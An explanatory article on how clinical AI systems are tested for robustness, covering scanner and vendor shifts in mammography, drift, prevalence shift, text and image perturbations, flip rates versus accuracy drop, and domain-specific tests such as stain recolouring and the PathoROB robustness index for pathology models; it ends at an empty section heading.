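# Combining general and domain-specific robustness tests for clinical AI, before and after deployment

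## What robustness means for clinical AI

Clinical AI is software based on machine learning that informs diagnosis, treatment, triage or medical documentation. Developers train these systems on past cases, such as X-rays paired with a radiologist's findings, and then measure their accuracy on cases held back from training. They often also test them on a benchmark, a published set of test cases with known answers and a fixed scoring method, to compare them with other models. Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when its inputs or surroundings differ from those it was developed with.

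*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) sorts the meanings of robustness in 274 studies into eight concepts. Some, such as tolerance of wrong labels in the training data, matter mainly while developers are building a model. Others matter once a hospital has the finished product: tolerance of degraded inputs, missing data and deliberate attacks, and transfer to a new site or population.

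### A new scanner

Suppose a hospital uses a model to read mammograms and then replaces its X-ray machine with one from another manufacturer. Images of the same patients will look different because each manufacturer uses its own detector and image-processing software. Radiologists adjust to the difference, but the model may not. All its training images came from the old machine, so nothing in training taught it to ignore the grain, contrast or edge sharpness they shared. The same tissue now produces different pixels, which can change the model's score. This difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. The model's original test result was correct, but it applies only to images from the old machine.

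Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, measured how a change of manufacturer affects a simple task, deciding whether a breast falls in the densest quarter. They trained one model on images from Hologic machines alone. On unseen Hologic images it reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.98. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen dense breast above a randomly chosen non-dense one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The same model reached 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56 on General Electric (GE) images. Five more models, each trained on a different set of Hologic images, all scored between 0.974 and 0.982 on the Hologic test, so luck in training does not explain the gap. A model trained on images from all three manufacturers did best overall. The study could not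 determine whether the detectors or the processing software caused the drop in performance.

Those were research models for breast density, but Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found a milder version of the failure in a commercial cancer detector. They ran it retrospectively on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The product gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100, and the user picks a threshold above which a case counts as suspicious. With one threshold for all machines, the software flagged 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens images, 90.5% on GE images and 65.7% on Philips images. Philips images generally scored lower, with a median of 3, compared with 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE. A company executive said the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which Blum and colleagues suspect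 is the reason. Lowering the threshold for the Philips machine alone raised the share of cancers flagged on its images to 77.1%. That machine's images included only 35 cancers, so the size of the gap is quite uncertain (the 95% interval around 65.7% runs from 48% to 81%).

A shift can therefore harm a model's performance in two ways. It can destroy the model's ability to rank cases, as with the Hologic model on GE images, and then no threshold will help. It can also raise or lower the scores while leaving the ranking intact, and then a new threshold recovers some or all of the lost performance.

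### Kinds of shift

A new scanner is a natural shift because nobody introduced it to fool the model. In an adversarial shift, someone tries to fool the model, for example by adding faint noise designed to flip a diagnosis or by hiding an instruction in a document that a language model will read. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), whose *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* supplies most of the terms used here, note that the boundary is getting harder to draw because an accidental crop or a lost line of text can disrupt a model much as an attack would. The distinction still matters when reading test results, because an adversarial test may use an input that no clinic will ever produce. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies of medical language models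 and judged that only 11 used scenarios a clinician could plausibly create. Most of the others relied on deliberate deception.

Average-case robustness is performance over all the test conditions together, and worst-case robustness is performance under the least favourable one. In the Swiss data, the software flagged 83.8% of all cancers at the common threshold, but only 65.7% of those imaged on Philips, the worst case by machine. The average therefore overstates the chance that the software will flag a cancer in a woman whose mammogram is taken on a Philips machine. Xian and colleagues consider worst-case measures more useful where the stakes are high. However, the worst-performing group is often small, and its figure is then the least certain.

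Five kinds of robustness come up again and again in medicine.

**Patient group.** A model should work for people of different ages, sexes, ethnicities and incomes, but checking this takes a lot of data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's mammography system with human readers on 115,973 women and found no notable differences across subgroups. However, the mixed-ethnicity group contained only 21 cancers. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues estimate that a result precise to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

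**Equipment vendor.** Robustness to equipment covers a machine's settings as well as its make. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 systems in the UK and found that image-processing versions, processing settings and dose levels varied between them. The audit did not measure how this variation affects AI systems, but the variation means that a claim that an AI system works on Hologic machines may not be specific enough.

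**Change over time.** Kelly and colleagues set the Google system's threshold on data from around 2016 and ran it silently at two London screening services from late 2023. It marked 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The AUC was still 0.98, so the system still ranked cases well, but the old threshold was no longer suitable, probably partly because of newer machines and a different mix of cases. If the system had been in routine use throughout, this would have been drift, a distribution shift that arises after deployment. Drift is the main reason for post-deployment monitoring, the continued checking of a system's inputs, outputs and results while clinicians are using it.

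A change in disease prevalence can worsen a model's results even when the model and the images stay the same. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) gives the example of a model with a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80% of the ill) and a specificity of 90% (it clears 90% of the healthy). Among 100 patients of whom 50 are ill, it raises 40 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so 89% of its alarms are right. Among 100 patients of whom 10 are ill, it raises 8 correct alarms and 9 false ones, so fewer than half are right. Epidemics can change prevalence, and *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) also lists the season and biased selection of cases as causes. Biased selection is hard to avoid because developers tend to fill their datasets with ill patients, who are rare in a screening clinic.

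Tests of **medical knowledge** apply mainly to language models. Some make label-preserving changes, which leave the correct answer the same. For example, replacing a drug's brand name with its generic name should not change the model's answer. Other tests give the model a false statement about the patient's history, or reverse a scientific finding, and check the model's subsequent output for errors.

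### General and domain-specific tests

A hospital can look for these weaknesses before the new scanner arrives by imitating the change with perturbations. A perturbation is a deliberate change to a test input, made to see whether the output changes when it should not.

A general, or domain-agnostic, robustness test requires no medical knowledge to apply. A domain-specific test draws on knowledge of a medical field, its equipment, its language or its patients. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for medical images, makes this distinction by classing 12 of its 40 perturbation types as base and 28 as medical-specific. In practice there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds, as these five tests show.

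| Test | What the tester needs to know | Place on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Add random noise to the pixels of an image | Nothing about medicine | General |
| Put typos into a question | The language | General |
| Blur an image as if something had moved | Nothing, or the physics of the scanner | Hard to place |
| Vary the radiation dose or image reconstruction of a CT scan | How CT scanners form an image | Domain-specific |
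| Ask about two drugs that interact dangerously | Pharmacology | Domain-specific |

A motion blur test can be general or domain-specific, depending on how the tester creates the perturbation. In a photograph, movement during the exposure smears the picture along the path of the movement, and image-processing libraries have filters that imitate this. An MRI scanner gathers its signal over minutes, as a set of spatial frequencies that software later converts into a picture. If the patient moves during the scan, the picture can show ripples and faint ghost copies of the anatomy as well as blur. Applying the photographic filter to an MRI scan is therefore a general test, while altering the raw signal the way a moving head would is a domain-specific test.

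General tests can also be relevant to hospitals. One study in the review by Balendran and colleagues used blur, brightness changes and JPEG compression because they are plausible in a medical setting. General tests are easy to run and compare across models, but they cannot cover a fault that takes medical knowledge to imagine.

### What developers have tested so far

Much of the recent work concerns foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. A biomedical foundation model might answer patients' questions, read scans or draft reports, so it can fail in many more ways than a program that only measures breast density.

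Xian and colleagues looked at more than 50 of these models and recorded the evidence of robustness for each. They found none for 31.4% of the models. The most common evidence, found for 33.3%, was consistent performance across several datasets. Fewer models had been evaluated on data from external sites (9.8%), shifted data (5.9%) or synthetic data (3.9%). The percentages fit a sample of 51, so these last three groups would contain five, three and two models. Perturbation tests belong mostly to the shifted and synthetic groups, the two smallest.

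According to *Companion repo for robustness specification in biomedical foundation models (BFMs)*, the survey's online data page, the team picked the models from existing lists, review papers and web searches, and most date from 2023 and 2024. The sample is therefore not random and does not represent the newest systems. Still, a third of the models had no robustness test at all, a large share that led Xian and colleagues to propose a written list of conditions to test for each clinical task.

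Xian and colleagues do not think consistent results across datasets are enough to show that the other third of the models are safe, because "the relationships between datasets are generally unknown". Their category for this third even includes public datasets that developers had used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task. Two datasets with different names can also share images, patients or hospitals, and consistent results on both are then weak evidence of how a model will perform somewhere new.

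In brain-tumour MRI, for example, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) checked the public datasets behind much of the research and found that 82.9% of the images in one, SARTAJ, also appear in another, Nickparvar (*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*). A model trained on Nickparvar and tested on SARTAJ as "external" data would therefore be tested mostly on its own training images.

Vangala and colleagues removed the 460 images in Nickparvar's test set that had a near-twin in its training set. They expected this overlap to have inflated scores, but balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) barely changed, and if anything rose. They then trained a simple model on file properties alone, such as pixel dimensions, file size and compression settings. It separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, against 0.989 for the best neural network. The tumour-free images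 came from a different source than the tumour images, and their files differed as a result. The networks never saw the file properties, but pixels also carry traces of their source. The benchmark therefore cannot distinguish a network that recognises tumours from one that recognises sources, which would be useless in a hospital. This does not prove that the networks ignored the tumours.

Pathology has the same problem with hospitals. Many of its benchmarks draw on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour data. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) traced the identifiers and found that every patient in one test set, WSI-VQA, also appeared in the training set of a different benchmark. WSI-VQA's own training and test sets had no patients in common, but every hospital in the test set was also in the training set. This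 overlap matters because laboratories stain and scan slides differently, and models pick up those differences. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared slides that such models treat as similar and found that Virchow2 was the only model in which cancer type had more influence than the medical centre.

Overlap alone does not prove that a particular model trained on the test cases, and *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) treats it as circumstantial evidence. Even fully separate datasets would not establish robustness, since they may all consist of clean, complete cases in the same format. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), models with similar leaderboard scores behaved very differently when testers withheld images, changed the format or replaced the incorrect answer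 options. Consistency across datasets shows that a model can handle the differences between them, but those differences are usually undocumented, whereas a tester who perturbs a case knows what changed.

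## General tests that need no medical knowledge

In every general test, a tester runs a model on cases with known answers, perturbs the inputs, runs the model again and compares the outputs.

### Changes to images

Most image tests derive from ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this dataset, which is built from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Programs apply 15 kinds of corruption, including random noise, blur, JPEG compression and changes of brightness or contrast. Each kind has five severity levels, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. For each kind of corruption, the tester adds up the model's error rates at the five levels.

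Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's summed error rates by those of AlexNet, an older network, on the same images. ResNet-50, a later network, averaged 76.7 on a scale where AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. But ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors on the clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%). When they counted only the errors added by corruption, networks had hardly improved since AlexNet.

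A companion set, ImageNet-P, covers rotation. It shows a photograph turning a little at a time over more than 30 frames, and the tester counts how often the model's answer changes between consecutive frames.

ImageNet-C is now a weak test for models trained on images from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures in LAION-400M, a web-scale training set, and recent models' scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off. A high score may therefore mean only that the model was trained on these corruptions. That may be enough for a hospital worried about blur, since the model does handle blur, but the score is poor evidence that the model will handle faults that were absent from its training data. Li and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures,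 but clinics won't produce these distortions either.

The severity levels make models comparable, but they have no clinical meaning. Level 3 noise does not correspond to any particular radiation dose or scanner fault.

### Changes to text

Most text tests in medicine use one of five changes. The examples below show how each might alter the sentence "The patient has had a sore heel since starting the new tablets."

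| Change | Result | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | The pateint has had a sore heel since startng the new tablets. | Hurried typing |
| Homophones | The patient has had a soar heal since starting the new tablets. | Errors in dictation |
| Deleted words | The patient has had a heel since starting the tablets. | Missing or withheld information |
| Paraphrase | The patient's heel began to hurt after a change of medication. | Another person's wording |
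| Word order | Since starting the new tablets, the patient has had a sore heel. | Another person's sentence structure |

A typo that a reader barely notices can affect a language model's output because the model processes text as tokens, which are common words and fragments of words. "Patient" may be a single token, while "pateint" breaks into several fragments that are rare in the training data.

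A few lines of code can generate typos and deletions, but paraphrases usually require a second language model. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a free IBM tool with 68 text perturbations. The tool's rule-based changes always give the same output for the same text, settings and random seed, but rewrites that depend on a language model can differ each time.

### Searching for the worst change

Random typos and noise measure average-case robustness. To measure the worst case, a tester sets a maximum distance ε from the original input and searches within it for a change that makes the model wrong. The distance might be the largest change to any one pixel in an image, or the number of altered characters in a text. Worst-case accuracy is the share of cases the model gets right under every change within ε.

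The search tailors the change to the model being tested, so it finds failures that random changes would almost never hit. But it cannot easily prove that a model has no such failures. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that newer attacks have often quickly defeated new defences, so a search that finds nothing may have missed failures that a better one would find.

### Accuracy drop and flip rate

Two figures summarise most of these tests. For *n* cases:

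accuracy drop = (number correct on clean inputs − number correct on perturbed inputs) ÷ *n*

flip rate = number of cases whose output changed ÷ *n*

Testers usually report the accuracy drop in percentage points and the flip rate as a percentage. The two can differ widely. Suppose a triage model sends each of ten patients to the emergency department (ED), to a general practitioner (GP) or home, and a tester then adds typos to their messages.

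| Patient | Correct answer | Clean message | With typos | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ED | ED | ED | None |
| 2 | ED | ED | GP | Broken |
| 3 | ED | GP | ED | Repaired |
| 4 | GP | GP | GP | None |
| 5 | GP | GP | Home | Broken |
| 6 | GP | Home | GP | Repaired |
| 7 | Home | Home | Home | None |
| 8 | Home | Home | Home | None |
| 9 | Home | GP | ED | Wrong both times |
| 10 | GP | GP | GP | None |

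The model scores seven out of ten both times, so the accuracy drop is zero. But five of the ten answers changed, a flip rate of 50%, and patient 2 no longer gets emergency care. The accuracy drop doesn't show these changes because the repaired answers offset the broken ones. If *b* of *n* answers break, *r* are repaired and *w* change from one wrong answer to another, the accuracy drop is (*b* − *r*) ÷ *n* and the flip rate is (*b* + *r* + *w*) ÷ *n*.

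Tran swapped easily confused words in a set of science questions, which changed around fifty of each model's answers but barely affected accuracy. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about chest X-rays from the PadChest collection with 78.7% accuracy, but rewording the questions flipped 74% of its predictions.

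A flip rate means little unless the tester says how the flips were counted. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reworded yes/no questions about chest X-rays, with about four rewordings per question for the PadChest dataset. MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, changed its answer for 13.1% of the PadChest rewordings. If each of four rewordings had a 13% chance of causing a flip, independently of the others, about 43% of questions would flip at least once. Testers could report either number as "the flip rate". Language models can also answer the same question differently twice, because they often choose words partly at random. Testers need to switch off this randomness or repeat the original question to measure how often the answer changes without rewording.

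A low flip rate can be a bad sign if the model is ignoring the image. On questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma-27B flipped its answer 9.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% for MedGemma-4B. But when Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a plain grey image, MedGemma-27B kept the same answer for 85.0% of questions, compared with 66.4% for MedGemma-4B. Some of MedGemma-27B's consistency probably came from answering without using the image.

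### Two 2026 studies of health-related language models

*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tests the effects of typos, homophones and word deletion, which it calls redaction. Joshi and colleagues ran GPT and Llama on three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by type of disease, and answering questions about a patient's notes. They ran BlueBERT on only the first two. They applied typos and deletions at levels of 10%, 30% and 50%, and homophones at 10%, 20% and 30%, and compared each score with the score on the original text.

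Their headline result covers 270 scenarios. Performance improved in 38, stayed stable in 113 (a loss of under 5% of the original score), fell in 104 and lost more than half its value in 15. These scenarios are not 270 separate experiments, however. There were 72 combinations of model, task, perturbation and level, and the larger number comes from scoring each with three or four metrics. Counting each experiment once gives a clearer picture:

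| Change | Improved | Stable | Lost 5–50% | Lost over half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Deleting words did the most harm and caused all four collapses. Of the 15 collapses in the larger count, 12 involved GPT and 12 came from the tweets, the least medical of the three tasks. The study measured changes in average scores, so it cannot show how many individual answers flipped in the "stable" experiments.

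*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) compared the effects of lexical changes (replacing medical terms with synonyms) and syntactic changes (restructuring or rephrasing the sentence). The test used 100 questions per condition from MedMCQA, a large set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and five models: GPT-3.5, Llama 3, BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT. The models' "response rate" was 98.1–99.4% on the original questions, 95.7–96.3% after lexical changes and 93.2–94.8% after syntactic changes. The medical models were no more stable than the general ones. Under syntactic changes, BioLlama3 lost 5.8 points and Llama 3 lost 4.6.

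It is unclear what those points measure. Alkaeed defines the response rate as the share of valid responses, but counts a wrong diagnosis as a failure in a worked example and reports nearly the same figures as accuracy in the conclusion. Accuracy of 98% or more would be surprising for such old models on exam questions, so the figures more likely measure valid responses than correct ones. With 100 questions, a fall of five points is only about five questions.

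Neither study provides much evidence about current systems. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, Llama 3 from 2024, and BlueBERT, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT from 2019. Joshi and colleagues give no version numbers for GPT or Llama in their main text, but any version they could have used is now out of date.

Newer models still have this problem, though the best evidence comes from outside medicine. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered public benchmarks with changes that preserved their meaning, and found that these changes affected frontier models, including those that reason before answering. According to Tran's summary of the results, accuracy fell by up to 12%, and a single change reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. A hospital that chooses between two products by their scores on unaltered benchmarks could therefore pick the less robust one.

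### What general tests do well

General tests take little work to prepare. Each rule-based change in Tran's tool takes a median of 24 microseconds, so most of the computing time goes to running the model again. Clinicians don't have to write new cases, because the tests reuse the existing cases and answers.

General tests also let people compare systems, if everyone applies the same changes. Tran points out that research teams usually write their own versions of each perturbation, and small differences between versions make the results hard to compare. With a shared tool and a fixed random seed, two hospitals can test two products with exactly the same typos.

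A general test can expose a fault that no medical expert would have suspected. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed patients' messages in nine ways and asked four language models, all now old and including GPT-4, whether the patient could manage at home. Adding extra spaces raised the share of changed recommendations by 6.4 percentage points, and typos by 7.0. With the extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Nothing in medicine suggests that extra spaces should affect women's care, so a tester working only from medical knowledge would have had no reason to try them.

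### When a harmless change alters the right answer

All these measurements assume that the perturbation is label-preserving. In medicine a very small change can break that assumption:

- A typo that removes the decimal point from "2.5 mg" gives "25 mg", ten times the dose.
- Deleting one word turns "no chest pain" into "chest pain". Some tests delete common filler words on the theory that they carry little meaning, and standard lists of such words include "no" and "not".
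- A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Mirroring a chest X-ray moves the heart to the wrong side and a collapsed left lung to the right.
- Lower contrast can make a faint lesion disappear, after which "no lesion visible" is a fair reading of the image.

In each case the answer key still has the old answer, so the tester marks a model wrong for responding correctly to the new input and right for ignoring the change. Limiting the size of the change does not help, because size is measured in pixels or characters, regardless of what they mean.

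Joshi and colleagues illustrate redaction with a question about a patient's "scleral icterus" (yellowing of the whites of the eyes) and "quality of life". The redacted version asks about the patient's "scleral and overall quality of". A worse answer to the redacted question may be due more to the missing information than to a fragile model. Some score improvements in published tests are also doubtful. One abstract about gallbladder cancer was officially labelled "digestive system disease", but the model called it a neoplasm (a tumour), which is also true. When the test garbled the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model gave the official answer and its score went up.

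Automatic checks can catch some test edits that change a text's meaning. Tran had a language model compare texts before and after each edit. It judged that all of the formatting changes preserved the meaning, but only 74% of the word changes did. Sadanandan and Behzadan used a language model to filter their rewordings and rejected 93.3% of those built on negation. For example, "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Can a pneumothorax be ruled out?" concern the same finding but have opposite correct answers. Alkaeed instead chose synonyms with software that scores how similar two terms are, and gives "stethoscope" as a replacement for "auscultation", although auscultation is the act of listening to the body and a stethoscope is the instrument. Alkaeed acknowledges that similarity scores can also miss a negation.

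Faulty rewordings explain only some of the flips. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, a version of the X-ray model with extra training changed its answer to 114 of 861 questions when they were reworded. Only ten of those flips came from rewordings that had changed what the question asked.

### Having clinicians check a sample

The most direct remedy is to have clinicians answer a random sample of the perturbed cases without seeing the originals or the model's outputs. If their answer to a case differs from the answer key, the perturbation may have changed the correct answer.

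Even a modest sample can show roughly how often a model flips without good reason. Suppose a model flips on 12% of cases, and clinicians find that the right answer changed in 6 of 200 sampled cases, or 3%. Even if the model flipped on every case where the right answer changed, it still flipped without good reason on about 9% of cases. The 95% interval around the 3% runs from 1.4% to 6.4%, so a cautious tester would put the rate of unjustified flips at no less than 5 or 6%.

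For images, the same check can set the highest severity level. Li and colleagues tested 19 people on their distorted photographs and tuned the top level so that either people or a standard vision model did no better than guessing. A hospital would want to set its top level lower, at the point where its radiologists can no longer read the scan. Beyond that point, the useful test is whether the system rejects the image as unreadable.

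Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, carried out the check on a large scale. They changed the tone or the patient's gender in written cases and asked ten physicians and five language models the same triage questions. Three physicians read each version, and none saw two versions of the same case. Gourabathina and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority answer had stayed the same. On these, averaged over the four kinds of change, DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2 points of accuracy, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, GPT-4o lost 3.6 and MedGemma-27B lost 1.3. For at least two of these models, then, the drop cannot be mainly due to edits that changed the correct answer. The models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures are better evidence about the method than about current products.

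The physicians' own accuracy on the same cases rose by 0.8 points, but that comparison is weaker than it looks, because the filter removed every case on which the physicians' majority answer had changed, so their score could hardly have changed. Gourabathina and colleagues also acknowledge that an unchanged yes or no doesn't prove that two versions are equivalent. For example, two patients may both need to see a doctor, but one may need to go much sooner.

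Clinicians also disagree about unchanged cases. In an earlier study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students answered similar questions and agreed only moderately even on the original cases. When the students read summaries written by a language model, they recommended fewer tests and more self-care. The summaries may have left something out, or the students may have reacted to the style. A tester can separate ordinary disagreement from the effect of the perturbation by giving some unchanged cases to a second group of clinicians and counting how often their majority answer differs from the first group's.

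## Domain-specific tests built from medical knowledge

A domain-specific test starts from a known way in which clinical data go wrong. Building one takes four steps:

1. Name a mechanism that degrades data in practice, such as a weak batch of dye or a metal hip.
2. Reproduce it, either by simulation or by collecting real cases.
3. Have clinicians confirm that the cases are realistic and that the correct answer is still known.
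4. Measure how much the system's results change.

Tissue staining is a good example. Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin slices of tissue, which are nearly transparent until a laboratory stains them. The usual stain, H&E, combines haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, with eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Laboratories use different recipes and soaking times, so the same tumour can look pale in one hospital and dark in another.

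Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, built a test from this variation. They first measured the colours in PLISM, a public dataset of 46 tissue types stained with 13 recipes and scanned on seven slide scanners. They dropped two recipes whose overnight soak made the colour unrealistically intense. They then chose four extremes from the rest: the palest stain, the darkest, the one whose two dyes looked most alike and the one whose dyes looked most different.

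They then recoloured slides from 738 patients with bowel cancer to match each extreme. For a pixel of brightness *I* under a light of brightness *I*₀, the optical density is −log(*I* ÷ *I*₀). Optical densities of different dyes add up, so software can split each pixel into its dyes:

optical density ≈ (amount of haematoxylin × its colour) + (amount of eosin × its colour) + a small remainder

Changing the amounts imitates a paler or darker stain, and changing the colours imitates another recipe. The shapes of the cells stay the same.

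Schoenpflug and colleagues tested 306 models, 300 of which they had trained themselves, on predicting microsatellite instability, a DNA-repair defect that affects treatment. The correct labels came from separate laboratory tests on the tumours, so they remained valid when the slides were recoloured. On the original slides, the AUC ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. The AUC gap between a model's best and worst staining conditions ranged from 0.007 to 0.079, and only ten models had both an AUC above 0.90 and a gap below 0.03. Those ten had nearly equal AUCs on the original slides, but their gaps ranged from 0.009 to 0.024, so the staining test showed differences between them that ordinary testing could not.

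The realism check is the weakest step in this example. Schoenpflug and colleagues support it with sample images rather than pathologists' ratings, and they acknowledge that blood, dead tissue and heavy pigment may not look right after recolouring.

### Equipment and acquisition

A CT scanner measures how much X-ray passes through the body from many angles, and software computes an image from these measurements. A metal hip blocks most of the X-rays along some paths, which leaves a weak, noisy signal. It also absorbs low-energy rays more than high-energy ones, so the beam no longer matches the software's assumptions. *SCMA* (2026) describes the resulting streaks, dark bands and distorted anatomy.

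Testers can rarely get scans of the same patient with and without a metal implant, because surgeons seldom remove implants, as *Cone-Beam CT Image Quality Enhancement Using A Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) points out. Testers instead digitally add a metal shape to a clean scan, calculate the measurements a scanner would have made, and reconstruct the image from them. *Diffusion Model Regularized Implicit Neural Representation for CT Metal Artifact Reduction* (2025) did this with 200 clean scans and ten metal shapes to test software that removes the streaks metal causes. A tester could give the same streaked scans to a diagnostic model and compare its answers with the diagnoses from the clean scans. A radiologist would still need to check that no streak covers the lesion.

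MRI has a subtler fault called a bias field. The scanner's receiving coils pick up more signal from nearby tissue, so the same tissue looks gradually brighter toward one side of the image. This can mislead a model that relies on absolute brightness. Testers simulate the fault by multiplying the scan by a smooth map of light and dark areas. Cui and colleagues include both bias fields and metal streaks in their benchmark.

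Tests can match even random noise to the type of scan. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) uses Poisson noise for CT, Rician noise for MRI and speckle for ultrasound. X-rays arrive as individual photons, so a CT measurement is relatively noisier where fewer photons get through. MRI software usually displays the strength of a signal, which cannot be negative, so noise makes dark areas look lighter. General tests use Gaussian noise with the same spread everywhere, which imitates neither effect.

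### PathoROB and the robustness index

Recolouring changes one property of a slide, but hospitals also cut, preserve and scan tissue differently. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong, Hense and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, June 2026) presents PathoROB, which measures the combined effect of these differences on real slides. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute behind the work, PathoROB covers about 100,000 image patches, 28 tissue classes and 34 medical centres. The team used it to test 20 pathology foundation models.

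These models convert each patch into an embedding, a long list of numbers that other software then uses to make a diagnosis. Two patches are neighbours if their embeddings are similar. Ideally, a tumour patch would have other tumour patches as its neighbours, whichever hospital they came from. The robustness index measures how far this holds. For each patch, the tester finds a fixed number of nearest neighbours, leaves out those from the same slide and sorts the rest:

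| | Same hospital | Different hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **Same tissue class** | Ignored | Counts for biology |
| **Different tissue class** | Counts for the hospital | Ignored |

The tester ignores neighbours that share both properties or neither, because they cannot show which property brought the patches together. The index is then

robustness index = biology count ÷ (biology count + hospital count)

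with both counts added up over all patches. Suppose a tumour patch has ten neighbours: five tumour patches from its own hospital, three tumour patches from elsewhere, one normal patch from its own hospital and one normal patch from elsewhere. Only four of them count, three for biology and one for the hospital, which gives 0.75. A model scores 1 if every neighbour that counts is there for biology, and 0 if every one is there for the hospital.

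*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* used an earlier version of the index, which divided the number of same-class neighbours by the number of same-hospital neighbours. That version could exceed 1, so its scores are not comparable with those from the later version.

The 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025), which summarizes an earlier version of the study. Models trained on more data tended to score higher. A slide's hospital could be predicted from the embeddings with 88–98% accuracy. In one of BIFOLD's examples, a model classified a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

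An average over datasets can hide a near-total failure on one of them. Phikon-v2 averages 0.47, but Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, report 0.77 on oesophageal tissue and 0.02 on Camelyon, a set of lymph-node slides. This means that about 98% of the counted neighbours on Camelyon were the wrong tissue from the same hospital.

The index also leaves out many patches. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that only 10–46% of Camelyon patches, depending on the model, had any neighbour that counted. Two models' scores can therefore rest on different patches. Grisi and colleagues propose a margin that gives every patch a score:

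margin = (*d*_hospital − *d*_biology) ÷ (*d*_hospital + *d*_biology)

Here *d*_biology is the average distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from other hospitals, and *d*_hospital is the average distance to the five nearest patches of another class from the same hospital. A negative margin means that the hospital outweighs the biology. The margin ranked the models almost as the index did (a rank correlation of 0.95 on Camelyon), so the missing patches seem to have had little effect on the ranking. The margin also shows how many patches are at risk. Virchow2 tied for the highest median margin, but 12.9% of its patches had a margin of zero or below.

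A score for embeddings matters to patients only if it predicts wrong answers. To test this, Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis increasingly coincided. Models with a higher robustness index lost less performance, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 across three datasets. The researchers' own margin did about as well, but its correlations fell to between 0.64 and 0.85 when the test slides came from hospitals absent from the training data, as is the case for most hospitals that buy a product.

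A high robustness index doesn't mean a model is accurate. DINOv2-B, a model trained on everyday photographs, scored 0.561 on Camelyon, above 12 of the 20 pathology models, but it was worse than all 20 at telling tumour from normal tissue. The index also doesn't determine how a finished product will behave. Virchow2 scores higher than UNI2-h on PathoROB (0.86 against 0.76 in Filiot and colleagues' results), but in Schoenpflug and colleagues' staining test the classifiers built on UNI2-h were more stable. The classifier on top of a foundation model may or may not rely on the hospital signal in the embeddings, so a buyer needs to test the two together.

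### What stain normalisation and fine-tuning repaired

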